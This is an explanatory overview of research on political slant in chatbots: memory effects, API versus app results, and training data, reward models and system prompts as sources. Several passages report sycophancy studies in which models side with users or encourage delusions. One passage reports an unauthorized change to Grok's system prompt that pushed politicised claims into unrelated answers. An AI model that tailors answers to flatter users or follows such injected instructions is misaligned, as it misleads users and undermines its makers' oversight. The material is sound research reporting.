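The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton tested how this affects political answers. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own account. Some questions were about the candidates' positions or local election news. Others named a main concern, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for in the state's Senate race.

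The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, to allow for chance variation. Two LLM graders then rated all four answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which ones had used memory.

Two answers differed more when one was generated with memory on than when both were generated without it. The extra difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. An average difference of 0.5 points, for example, would rise to about 0.6.

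Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. That is about 0.08 points, the same as if one answer in twelve moved by a full point and the rest stayed the same. Most users would never notice this shift, though some answers changed much more.

In one of the project's two published examples, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. In the other, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about the cost of prescription drugs got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. Both answers moved towards the user's side, which made the Ohio answer more balanced. The project's summary describes answers with memory as more slanted, but its main comparison shows only that memory changes the slant, whether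 by increasing or reducing it.

The only two outright recommendations among the 576 voting-advice answers came when memory was on. Most of the shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, but saw no substantial overall difference in sources or tone.

These results are preliminary and, according to the project, may change. The participants came from only five states and had agreed to install the extension, so they may not be typical of ChatGPT's users.

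### Why one effect is large and the other small

A sentence about the asker's party reversed the political leaning of six models' answers, while months of remembered conversations barely changed ChatGPT's. Several differences between the studies help explain the contrast, although no experiment has measured how much each one contributes.

The most obvious difference is the strength of the cue. "As a conservative Republican" states the asker's politics immediately before the question. A user's ChatGPT memory may consist mainly of non-political details, such as recipes, a child's allergy and a preference for short answers. The Princeton researchers asked participants about their politics but never gave ChatGPT the replies, so it may have had little information about many participants' politics.

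The format of the answer also matters. When a model must choose one letter, a small change in the balance of its reasons can switch its answer from "oppose" to "favour", which is then counted as a complete reversal. In an answer several paragraphs long, the same change might only add an argument or move one nearer the top. Törnberg and Schimmel also used the survey questions that divide the parties most, whereas many of the Princeton questions asked for information, such as what had happened at a rally.

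Part of the contrast comes from how the studies report their results. The share of Democratic-leaning answers fell by 28 to 62 points because many answers crossed a midpoint, but answers moved towards Republicans by an average of only 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Princeton figure is an average movement from the start, in standard deviations, so it isn't directly comparable with either number.

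Finally, Törnberg and Schimmel compared an identified asker with an unidentified one, while the Princeton study compared memory on with memory off. ChatGPT can often access a user's name and rough location even with memory off, and every voting question included the user's main concern. If "protecting democracy" suggests that the user is a Democrat, ChatGPT could adapt to that clue without memory, and the study's comparison would not capture that. Its 0.10 therefore measures the effect of memory, and the total effect of who is asking may be larger.

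### The API and the app

Törnberg and Schimmel tested models through the API, while the Princeton researchers tested the app. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the research studio Convovo used the API to ask two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, telling them to name one candidate and not hedge. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect ChatGPT, which almost never named a candidate in the Princeton study. But the Princeton researchers didn't forbid hedging, so the difference in prompts may explain as much of the gap as the difference between the API and the app.

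To isolate the effect of the API, a researcher has to send the same prompts through both the API and the chatbot interface. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, did this for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with memory off and the prompts sent within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API.

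One of their tests measured sycophancy about personal disputes rather than politics. It used pairs of posts in which the second reversed who was in the wrong, and counted how often a model sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28 percentage points more often in the app than through the API. For one version of Gemini, the gap was 19 points.

Researchers can't easily correct for gaps between API and app scores. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts to their API requests, the average gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copies may have been out of date, and the companies do not confirm that the app and the API run exactly the same model.

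Either the ChatGPT app or the API can be more sycophantic, depending on the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations in which a simulated user drifted into delusions or conspiracy theories. With GPT-4o, harmful behaviour such as flattery and encouragement of the delusion was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app. With GPT-5, it was somewhat worse in the app. The study was small and did not cover ordinary politics, but it gives little reason to expect API results to err in one consistent direction.

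Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with an August test of the same API model. In August, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user, by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviours were ahead by a similar margin, although the model's name had not changed. A study of political sycophancy could become outdated just as quickly, so its date matters almost as much as the model's name.

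### The language of the question

The language of a question can change the answer even if the user reveals nothing else. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. He also cites research in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave significantly different answers on abortion in Polish than in Swedish.

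Sycophancy is one possible reason. A model might treat Polish as a sign that the user is from Poland, where many people are Catholic, and adapt its answer to match. But it might also have learned different arguments from Polish and Swedish text, in which case its answers would differ without any adjustment to the user. Refusals could have another cause, such as a filter that a company applies more strictly in some languages.

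A researcher could separate some of these explanations by having users write in English and mention that they live in Warsaw or Stockholm. If the answers on abortion still differed, the model would be responding to where users live. If the difference disappeared, language would be the more likely cause. A Russian speaker who gets no answer about Putin is affected the same way in either case, and can ask again in English only if they know it.

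## Where does the slant come from?

A chatbot can pick up a political slant from its pretraining text, from post-training or from its system prompt. To separate these causes, researchers have to examine the training data or compare the same model at different stages. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok don't give outsiders that kind of access to their main products. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller models that anyone can download, including a few whose developers also publish the training text.

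### Political text in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of three open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose models whose training collections do not overlap, so that a quirk in one could not affect all three results. Because OLMo's main collection takes up four terabytes, they randomly sampled 500,000 documents from it and 200,000 from most of the others. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English documents.

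Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covered everything without a clear lean, including text with no political content.

| Model | Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Main pretraining text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| OLMo 3 | Later, more selective pretraining text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
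| Falcon 2 | Pretraining text | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia | Pretraining text | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3 | Example answers for post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 | Preferred and rejected answers for post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The real imbalance may be larger, because when Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles labelled by people, it recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. They also sorted news articles in three of the collections by each outlet's known leaning, without using the classifier, and again found more from the left.

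To see whether models follow this text, Ceron and colleagues compared the two on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They scored each collection's stance on an issue as:

(supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the documents' stance is +0.5. To measure the models' stances, researchers used 239 statements from European voting quizzes. They put each statement to the models in 72 ways and asked for 30 answers to each version.

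Models tended to be most supportive on the issues where their training text was most supportive, with an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's stances and those in its training text. OLMo's correlation was above 0.9 even before post-training, which suggests that the pattern began earlier. Pythia's was 0.66, which could be due to chance, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers.

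Ceron and colleagues stress that this association does not establish a cause. Each correlation is based on only eight issues. The stances in the four pretraining collections were also almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon's answers would therefore probably match OLMo's training text about as well as Falcon's own training text, even though Falcon was not trained on OLMo's. To show that the text causes the slant, researchers would have to change the text and see whether the model changes too.

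### Experiments with partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues had already done this on a small scale in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They took two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and continued their pretraining on six text collections of similar size. Three came from news and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test.

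Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. Left-leaning Reddit posts caused the most striking change, moving RoBERTa's social score from +2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most of the other shifts were fairly small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

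The date of the training text also mattered. Feng and colleagues split their collections into text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the political centre. A developer who updates a model's training data may therefore unintentionally change its political slant.

The experiment shows that pretraining text can cause a slant, but it gives little evidence of how much this contributes to the slant of modern chatbots. The researchers trained each partisan version on text chosen for its politics, whereas ordinary training data contain a small share of political text from both sides. RoBERTa also cannot hold a conversation. It fills in missing words, so the researchers had to infer its slant from how it completed "I ___ with this statement."

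Feng and colleagues also trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false claims. The left-leaning versions were better at recognising hatred of Black people, and the right-leaning versions were better at recognising hatred of white people, usually by two percentage points or less. Each side's versions also tended to be stricter about false claims from the other side's media. A moderation tool built on such a model could therefore protect some users less well than others, even if nobody asked it a political question.

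Model size may matter too. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, tested seven open chat models in 14 languages and found that larger ones scored further towards the libertarian left. Results for the smaller version of the Aya Expanse model were spread around the centre of the Political Compass, while most of the larger version's results clustered on the libertarian left. Small models often answer inconsistently, which produces scores near the centre, so the finding does not necessarily mean that larger models absorb more left-wing opinion.

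### Which parties a model predicts well

Models can also treat parties unevenly in ways that have little to do with opinions. Lerner and Yvon found that models predict nationalist parties' texts less accurately than social democrats' texts. They also compared five models before and after post-training. On speeches from the European Parliament, almost exactly the same parties were hard to predict before and after, with a correlation of 0.97 or higher. The uneven treatment of parties in this test therefore seems to come from pretraining.

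The slant does not seem to be a simple preference for the left, because the models predicted speeches by the European Parliament's main centre-right group about as well as those by the main centre-left one, and did worse on the Greens and the liberals. A party's speeches might be easy to predict because the training data contain more of them, or because the party writes in the same official style as many other documents. Lerner and Yvon could not check either explanation, because the developers have not released the training data.

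### How human comparisons can create a slant

The arithmetic of reward models explains how a small preference among raters can become a large one in the chatbot. Developers adjust a reward model's scores until they predict which of two answers raters prefer:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score A about 0.41 higher than B. When developers then train the language model on these scores, they keep it fairly close to its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result, which real training only approximates:

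new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly the developer favours high scores. Suppose that A opposes voter ID laws, B supports them, and the model always gives one or the other. With the same six-to-four preference among raters, this is how often it would choose A after training:

| How often the model chose A before | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
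|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

With β at 10, a model that started with no preference opposes the laws almost every time, even though four in ten raters favoured the other answer. A model that learned to support the laws in pretraining is harder to shift. Developers can also aim for the same result by training the language model directly on the comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, alongside other methods.

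A slight preference among raters for answers that match their own opinions can make a chatbot strongly sycophantic. It is much less certain that raters' politics explain the usual left-leaning slant. To find out, researchers would need to know the raters' politics and which answers they preferred, but the makers of the leading chatbots do not publish this.

A 2023 study comparing models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of real Americans gave an early sign that post-training affects political slant. Gurgurov and colleagues summarise it as showing that pretrained models leaned conservative and that training on human feedback moved models to the left. But answers spread evenly across the options can look slightly conservative on that measure, so part of the apparent shift may come from models learning to give clear answers.

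### Reward models have values before raters teach them any

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may already favour some answers before it is trained on human comparisons. Christian and colleagues first noticed this when they had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom".

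Christian and colleagues then tested ten leading reward models with 54 versions of such questions. Those built on Llama gave higher rankings to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". The same difference appeared in the Llama and Gemma models themselves before any post-training.

To see whether human comparisons could remove the gap, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. About 100,000 comparisons largely closed it, though reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after that many.

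The Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and purity higher. Moral psychologists tend to associate care and fairness with liberals, and to give authority, loyalty and purity a larger place in conservative morality, so each group of models favored a mixture of liberal and conservative values. Christian and colleagues note that earlier researchers had observed a political bias in reward models, including some trained on data about truthfulness, but had not established its source.

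### Comparing models before and after post-training

The most direct way to measure the effect of post-training is to give the same questions to a model's pretrained version and its chat version. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven pairs of small models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They wrote 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate.

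The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, then asked which had acted *less* justifiably. A model that really favours China should choose China for the first question and the other country for the second. Only 31 scenarios passed this check reliably, and the main results are based on those.

Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for or against China, scoring −0.15 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Its chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The chat version also favoured an invented country called Zhaodong over another called Bretherland, so it seems to respond to how a name sounds as well as to what it has learned about real countries.

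In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from its maker's home country. The three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The fourth, 01.AI's Yi, moved slightly away. If each model's direction were a coin toss, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in eight. Only one Chinese model, Qwen, ended up clearly favouring China.

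Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training, but they acknowledge that a pretrained model might have preferences that a multiple-choice question does not reveal. The pretrained version of Mistral, for example, almost never answered with A or B. They also could not tell which part of post-training was responsible, or whether any company intended the result. The "humans" in their title could therefore be raters, people who wrote example answers, or managers who set the rules.

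Post-training can also make answers more balanced. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of 84 sentences to complete. The pretrained version's completions favored either side, depending on how the sentence began: it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but wrote that access to abortion should be "a right, not a privilege". The chat version described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments for and against abortion access.

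Tam also measured a pattern of activity inside the model that distinguishes tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. The pattern survived post-training, but the 84 prompts' scores on it fell within a much narrower range. In Tam's earlier work, artificially strengthening this pattern could make the chat version's text more partisan. Post-training had apparently taught the model to write balanced answers without removing its internal representation of partisan writing.

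Tam suggests that the left-leaning results of political questionnaires may come from their format, because a model that must agree or disagree cannot give a balanced answer. The format probably explains part of the difference between tests, but it cannot explain the left-leaning essays and speeches in *IssueBench*, where models could write balanced text and often did not. Tam's result also comes from one small model that Meta released in 2024.

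### Why the results are compatible

Ceron and colleagues trace political stances to pretraining, while Bladon and Bent trace geopolitical bias to post-training. Both can be right, partly because they asked about different things. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) also tested a Qwen model before and after post-training. They had models act out 20 political dilemmas, on subjects such as unions and free healthcare, and three LLM graders scored the values in the answers.

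| What the researchers measured | Model | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in political role-play, from −100 (right) to +100 (left) | Qwen | 25.7 | 26.1 |
| Preference for China, where 0 is none | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| How well the model predicts nationalist parties' texts, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best) | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Range of internal partisan scores across 84 prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.75 | 0.40 |

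Post-training hardly changed Qwen's values on domestic issues, but a Qwen model's preference for China changed greatly. The role-play scores exaggerate the lean to the left, because the graders gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of 15.5. The two Llama results are compatible too, since a model can write more balanced answers after post-training and still predict a nationalist speech less well than a social democratic one.

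Where the slant appears to come from also depends on the statistic used. Suppose a model's stances on three issues are +0.10, +0.05 and −0.10 before post-training, and +0.80, +0.40 and −0.80 afterwards. Their correlation with the training data is the same before and after, because every stance has been multiplied by eight. A test like Bladon and Bent's, which measures the strength of a preference, would show almost no slant before post-training and a strong slant afterwards.

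Something similar may have happened to OLMo. Its stances leaned the same way at every stage, but its pretrained version expressed them more weakly. Pretraining could set the direction of a slant, and post-training could then strengthen it or train the model to give balanced answers that hide it.

### Grok's instructions

A company can also change a chatbot's politics without retraining it. The best-documented case is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok not to name Musk when asked who spread misinformation, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt that required "a specific response on a political topic", as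 quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, IT-Online reported, and now has a public page for them.

Changes that xAI made openly also had political effects. In July 2025, it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that it could support, as Fortune (2025) reported. Grok then praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness, but restored it about a week later.

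The New York Times tested the effect of these prompts by sending Grok 41 political questions through the API, along with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times between May and July. In one example from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok declined to say under the May prompt whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July prompt, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

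By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on the government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI's business version, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

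This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between training text and answers, because the reporters could change the prompt and repeat the same questions. It also suggests that a system prompt is an unreliable way to steer a model, since so many answers moved in the opposite direction. Bladon and Bent saw a similar limit when they told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible. Its odds of choosing China as the country that had acted more justifiably fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

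There is also unusually good evidence that the changes to Grok were deliberate. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own causes (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

xAI's stated aim is neutrality, and a later prompt that Khetan and Khetan quote tells Grok to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on some political questions. In their role-play test, Grok averaged −7.8, while the other seven models scored between 25 and 39. Its results varied so much from one dilemma to another, however, that the average could not be distinguished from zero.

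### Chinese models and state rules

Governments can also slant chatbots by imposing political requirements on them. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that encourages people to overthrow the state.

The rules are one plausible reason DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on all five questions about China in the 2026 study by Alali and colleagues. But DeepSeek might also have learned those positions from Chinese text, much of which was subject to censorship before any developer collected it. Comparing DeepSeek's answers with GPT-5's cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

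Bladon and Bent's comparison of models before and after post-training could help to separate the possible sources of the slant, but it left out the subjects on which state rules probably matter most, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and the Tiananmen Square protests. On ordinary disputes between countries, the four Chinese companies' models differed even though the companies work under the same government. After post-training, Qwen strongly favoured China, two others were close to neutral, and Yi leaned somewhat against China.

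The rules also apply to services for the public in China, but researchers often test downloaded copies of the models. A company could enforce a ban with a filter in its Chinese app, and the downloaded copy would not contain that filter. To measure the effect of the rules, a researcher would need to put the same sensitive questions to the pretrained version, the chat version and the app.

### What outsiders can check in closed models

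Of these causes, a system prompt is the easiest for outsiders to test in a closed model. Anyone with access to the API can ask the same questions with and without a particular prompt, and any consistent difference is an effect of the prompt. But they cannot easily confirm that the company uses that prompt in its app. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on an instruction, beginning "You tell it like it is", that did not appear in the history of prompts xAI had published.

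Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's pretraining text, but they can make a reasonable guess about its slant. Ceron and colleagues found similar stances in collections that different developers had assembled and filtered in different ways, so if OpenAI and Anthropic also rely heavily on the web, their text may well lean the same way. However, they could have added licensed books or given more weight to some sources, and outsiders could not measure the effect.

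Companies disclose equally little about post-training. They publish some of the principles they want their models to follow, which is evidence of what they intend, but they do not release the raters' choices, the reward models or the pretrained versions of their leading chatbots. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from ChatGPT's answers alone whether a slant comes from its pretraining text, its raters or a rule that OpenAI chose on purpose.

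The timing of a change in a chatbot's slant can help narrow down the cause. If its answers about immigration change overnight and the company hasn't announced a new model, a new system prompt or filter is a more likely cause than new pretraining text, though the company could have replaced the model without changing its name.

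## Does making a chatbot more truthful make it less neutral?

Some of a chatbot's slant may come from stating facts accurately. A chatbot that attributes recent global warming mainly to human activity is correct, but it also agrees with most Democrats and contradicts many Republicans. Some researchers argue that an honest chatbot will therefore lean left, and that developers can make it look more neutral only by making it less accurate. Others, including Rozado, want a chatbot to follow the evidence on factual questions but generally take no side on questions that evidence cannot settle.

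### Factual, value-based and mixed questions

Whether humans are the main cause of recent global warming is a factual question, because evidence can answer it. A neutral chatbot applies the same standard of evidence whichever side the answer helps, and gives Republicans and Democrats the same answer. It does not have to give both sides equal space, but it should say when the evidence is weak or researchers disagree.

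"Is it wrong for the state to execute murderers?" is a value-based question. Two people can agree on every fact about the death penalty, including whether it deters crime, and still disagree about whether it is just. A chatbot has no correct verdict to report, so to be neutral it must present the main positions fairly and let the user decide.

Most policy questions involve both facts and values. Whether the government should raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would be lost, which economists can study, and partly on how much those jobs matter compared with higher pay for the people who keep theirs. A neutral answer includes the evidence about jobs, even if one side dislikes it, but lets the user decide how to weigh the two. The answer "Studies find small job losses, so the government should raise the minimum wage" takes a side because it makes that judgment for the user,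 even if its claim about the studies is accurate.

A chatbot can also appear to take a position when it states only a fact. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user asking what share of the budget should go to schools. If the chatbot replies only that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%.

### Teaching reward models to prefer the truth

If truth leans left, training a model on facts should move its politics to the left, even if none of the facts are political. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this with reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*.

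The researchers started with three sizes of Pythia, an open model that had only been pretrained. They trained each model on pairs of true and false answers to score the true one higher, instead of using human comparisons. The pairs came from four collections: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to get models to repeat falsehoods, and simple everyday facts that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote.

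The team then had these reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement was that investing in clean energy would create jobs, and the right-leaning one was that subsidies for clean energy waste taxpayers' money.

Across three model sizes and four collections, left-leaning statements got higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations. Larger models usually leaned further left.

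Fulay and colleagues also tested three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on ordinary human comparisons. All three favoured the left-leaning statements, and the largest favoured them most. But the models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not explain the difference.

### What could explain the result

The facts may have been less apolitical than they seemed. Fulay and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce a list of political keywords, searched the four collections for them and read the matches. About 2% of the examples in the collection of tempting questions had political content, compared with less than 1% in the others. The science questions included 35 examples about climate change, one of which asked about the main cause of recent warming. The researchers removed the political examples before training, and a separate check with a language model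 also found very few. A keyword search can still miss facts that matter in politics, such as the answer to a biology question about evolution.

Another possibility is that the reward models learned a style instead of the truth. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a model that had learned to mark down "not" would appear biased against conservative opinions. To test this, the team trained a much simpler program that scored statements using only single words and runs of two or three words. On the everyday facts written by AI, the program leaned the same way as the reward models, so style may well explain their lean there. On the other three collections, its scores had no clear relationship to the reward models' scores.

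The results by topic fit less well with the idea that truth leans left. The table combines the overall lean that Fulay and colleagues found with their adjustment for each topic. A positive number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Reward models trained on facts | Existing reward models |
|---|---|---|
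| Labour unions | +0.23 | +0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | +0.12 | +0.54 |
| Renewable energy | +0.11 | +0.86 |
| Immigration | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Climate change | +0.07 | +1.37 |
| Minimum wage | +0.01 | +0.60 |
| Taxation | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Death penalty | −0.15 | +0.48 |

If accuracy caused the leftward lean, the lean should be strongest on topics where the facts most clearly support the left, such as climate change. Yet the models trained on facts leaned more than three times as far left on labour unions as on climate. They also preferred right-leaning statements about the death penalty, although facts about science or geography have no bearing on whether executions are just. Many of the political statements say what the government *should* do, so accuracy alone cannot explain a preference between them.

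The lean may instead have been in Pythia from the start. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on, and Pythia's pretraining text contained 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Training the same Pythia models to prefer something unrelated to truth, such as correct spelling, would test this. If they still leaned left, the facts would not be the cause. Fulay and colleagues leave comparisons between truth and other training aims to future research.

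The political statements could also have skewed the results. When the team had a small Google model classify them, it gave the left-leaning statements an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. GPT-3.5 had written some conservative opinions in language more typical of liberals, so the two sides of a pair may not have been equally clear.

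*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used a different test and did not find a simple left-wing lean. It compared seven existing reward models, four of them from developers whose models Fulay and colleagues had also tested, with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The closest match was with people from the South who had less formal education. This kind of comparison can favour groups whose answers are spread evenly across the options, so the match does not show that the models share Southern politics. But it does suggest that a reward model's apparent politics depend on whether it is scoring political statements or survey answers.

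### Newer models and harder facts

Larger models usually know more, so if knowledge pulled models to the left, the lean would be expected to grow with size. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) also found that larger models sided more with left-leaning parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties. As in other tests, though, the smaller models may look centrist only because their answers are inconsistent.

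Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, studied a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained classifiers to use the model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from false ones on uncontroversial subjects, then applied them to disputed claims on topics such as climate change and Covid-19. The classifiers rated as true most of the claims that liberals tend to endorse, and one of them gave these claims a median 86% probability of being true.

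This looks like the pattern Fulay and colleagues found, but it can't separate slant from accuracy, because Kozlowski and colleagues recorded which side would probably endorse each claim, not whether the claim was correct. For example, a model that correctly rejects the claim of massive fraud in the 2020 election also agrees with liberals.

A better test needs questions with known answers. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, drew theirs from 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals, each about whether one thing raises or lowers another. They had four language models predict, without seeing the result, what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. In 878 of these, the published result matched one side's expectation, the interventionist's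 in 507 cases and the free-marketeer's in 371.

Lee and colleagues then asked 20 models to predict the results. On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the result favoured the interventionists and 59.8% of the time when it favoured the free-marketeers. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate when the result favoured the interventionists. The average gap was still 9.5 percentage points after the researchers matched the two groups of findings for subject and difficulty.

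Part of this gap could appear even if the models had no slant. The interventionists were right in 58% of the cases. A model that knew nothing about a particular study, but guessed in the same proportion, would be right about 58% of the results that favoured intervention and 42% of those that favoured markets. The 20 models chose the interventionist side in 59.5% of the predictions that matched either side, so on average they leaned only slightly further that way than the published evidence. Some models leaned much further. Alibaba's Qwen 3-8B wrongly took the interventionist side more often than it wrongly took the free-market side, by a margin equal to 17% of all its errors.

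Post-training also made Qwen 3-8B more accurate but less even-handed. Its accuracy on the contested findings rose from 46% to 58%, but the gap between its accuracy on pro-intervention and pro-market findings doubled, from 10 points to 20. This trade-off is avoidable, as Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the 20 models on both kinds of finding, at about 83% each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly more accurate on pro-market findings than on pro-intervention ones, and the newest models generally had a smaller gap in favour of intervention.

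A chatbot can also show a political lean on topics it lacks the knowledge to judge accurately. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) reports that ChatGPT disproportionately rejected statements related to the AfD, a far-right German party, even when it lacked the relevant knowledge. The model had more reliable knowledge of the study's two right-wing parties than of its two left-leaning ones, so ignorance of the right does not explain the pattern. ChatGPT seems to have doubted statements because they named the party.

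### The argument that a left-leaning slant is inevitable

Hagendorff goes further than saying that truth sometimes favours the left. He argues that a well-trained model must lean left:

1. Developers train models to be harmless and honest.
2. A harmless model avoids hate speech, harassment and exclusion. These aims rest on preventing harm and treating people fairly, which he regards as closer to the left's values.
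3. An honest model follows the best evidence and expert consensus, which the far right more often rejects on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.
4. A harmless and honest model will therefore lean left, and removing the lean would make it more harmful or less honest.

Hagendorff supports his description of the left with research that associates liberals with open-mindedness and reflective thinking, and left-leaning governments with less inequality, lower military spending and better public health. He accepts that many studies of chatbots' politics used poor methods, but thinks there are too many similar results for the lean to be an illusion.

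The premise about honesty is persuasive for settled facts. A chatbot that treated climate change denial as a respectable scientific position might please more conservatives, but it would mislead them. But honesty can explain only part of the slant. It does not require a chatbot to take any particular view on whether executions are just, and the evidence does not always favour the left. Among results in the economics test that matched one side's view, more than four in ten supported the free-market side.

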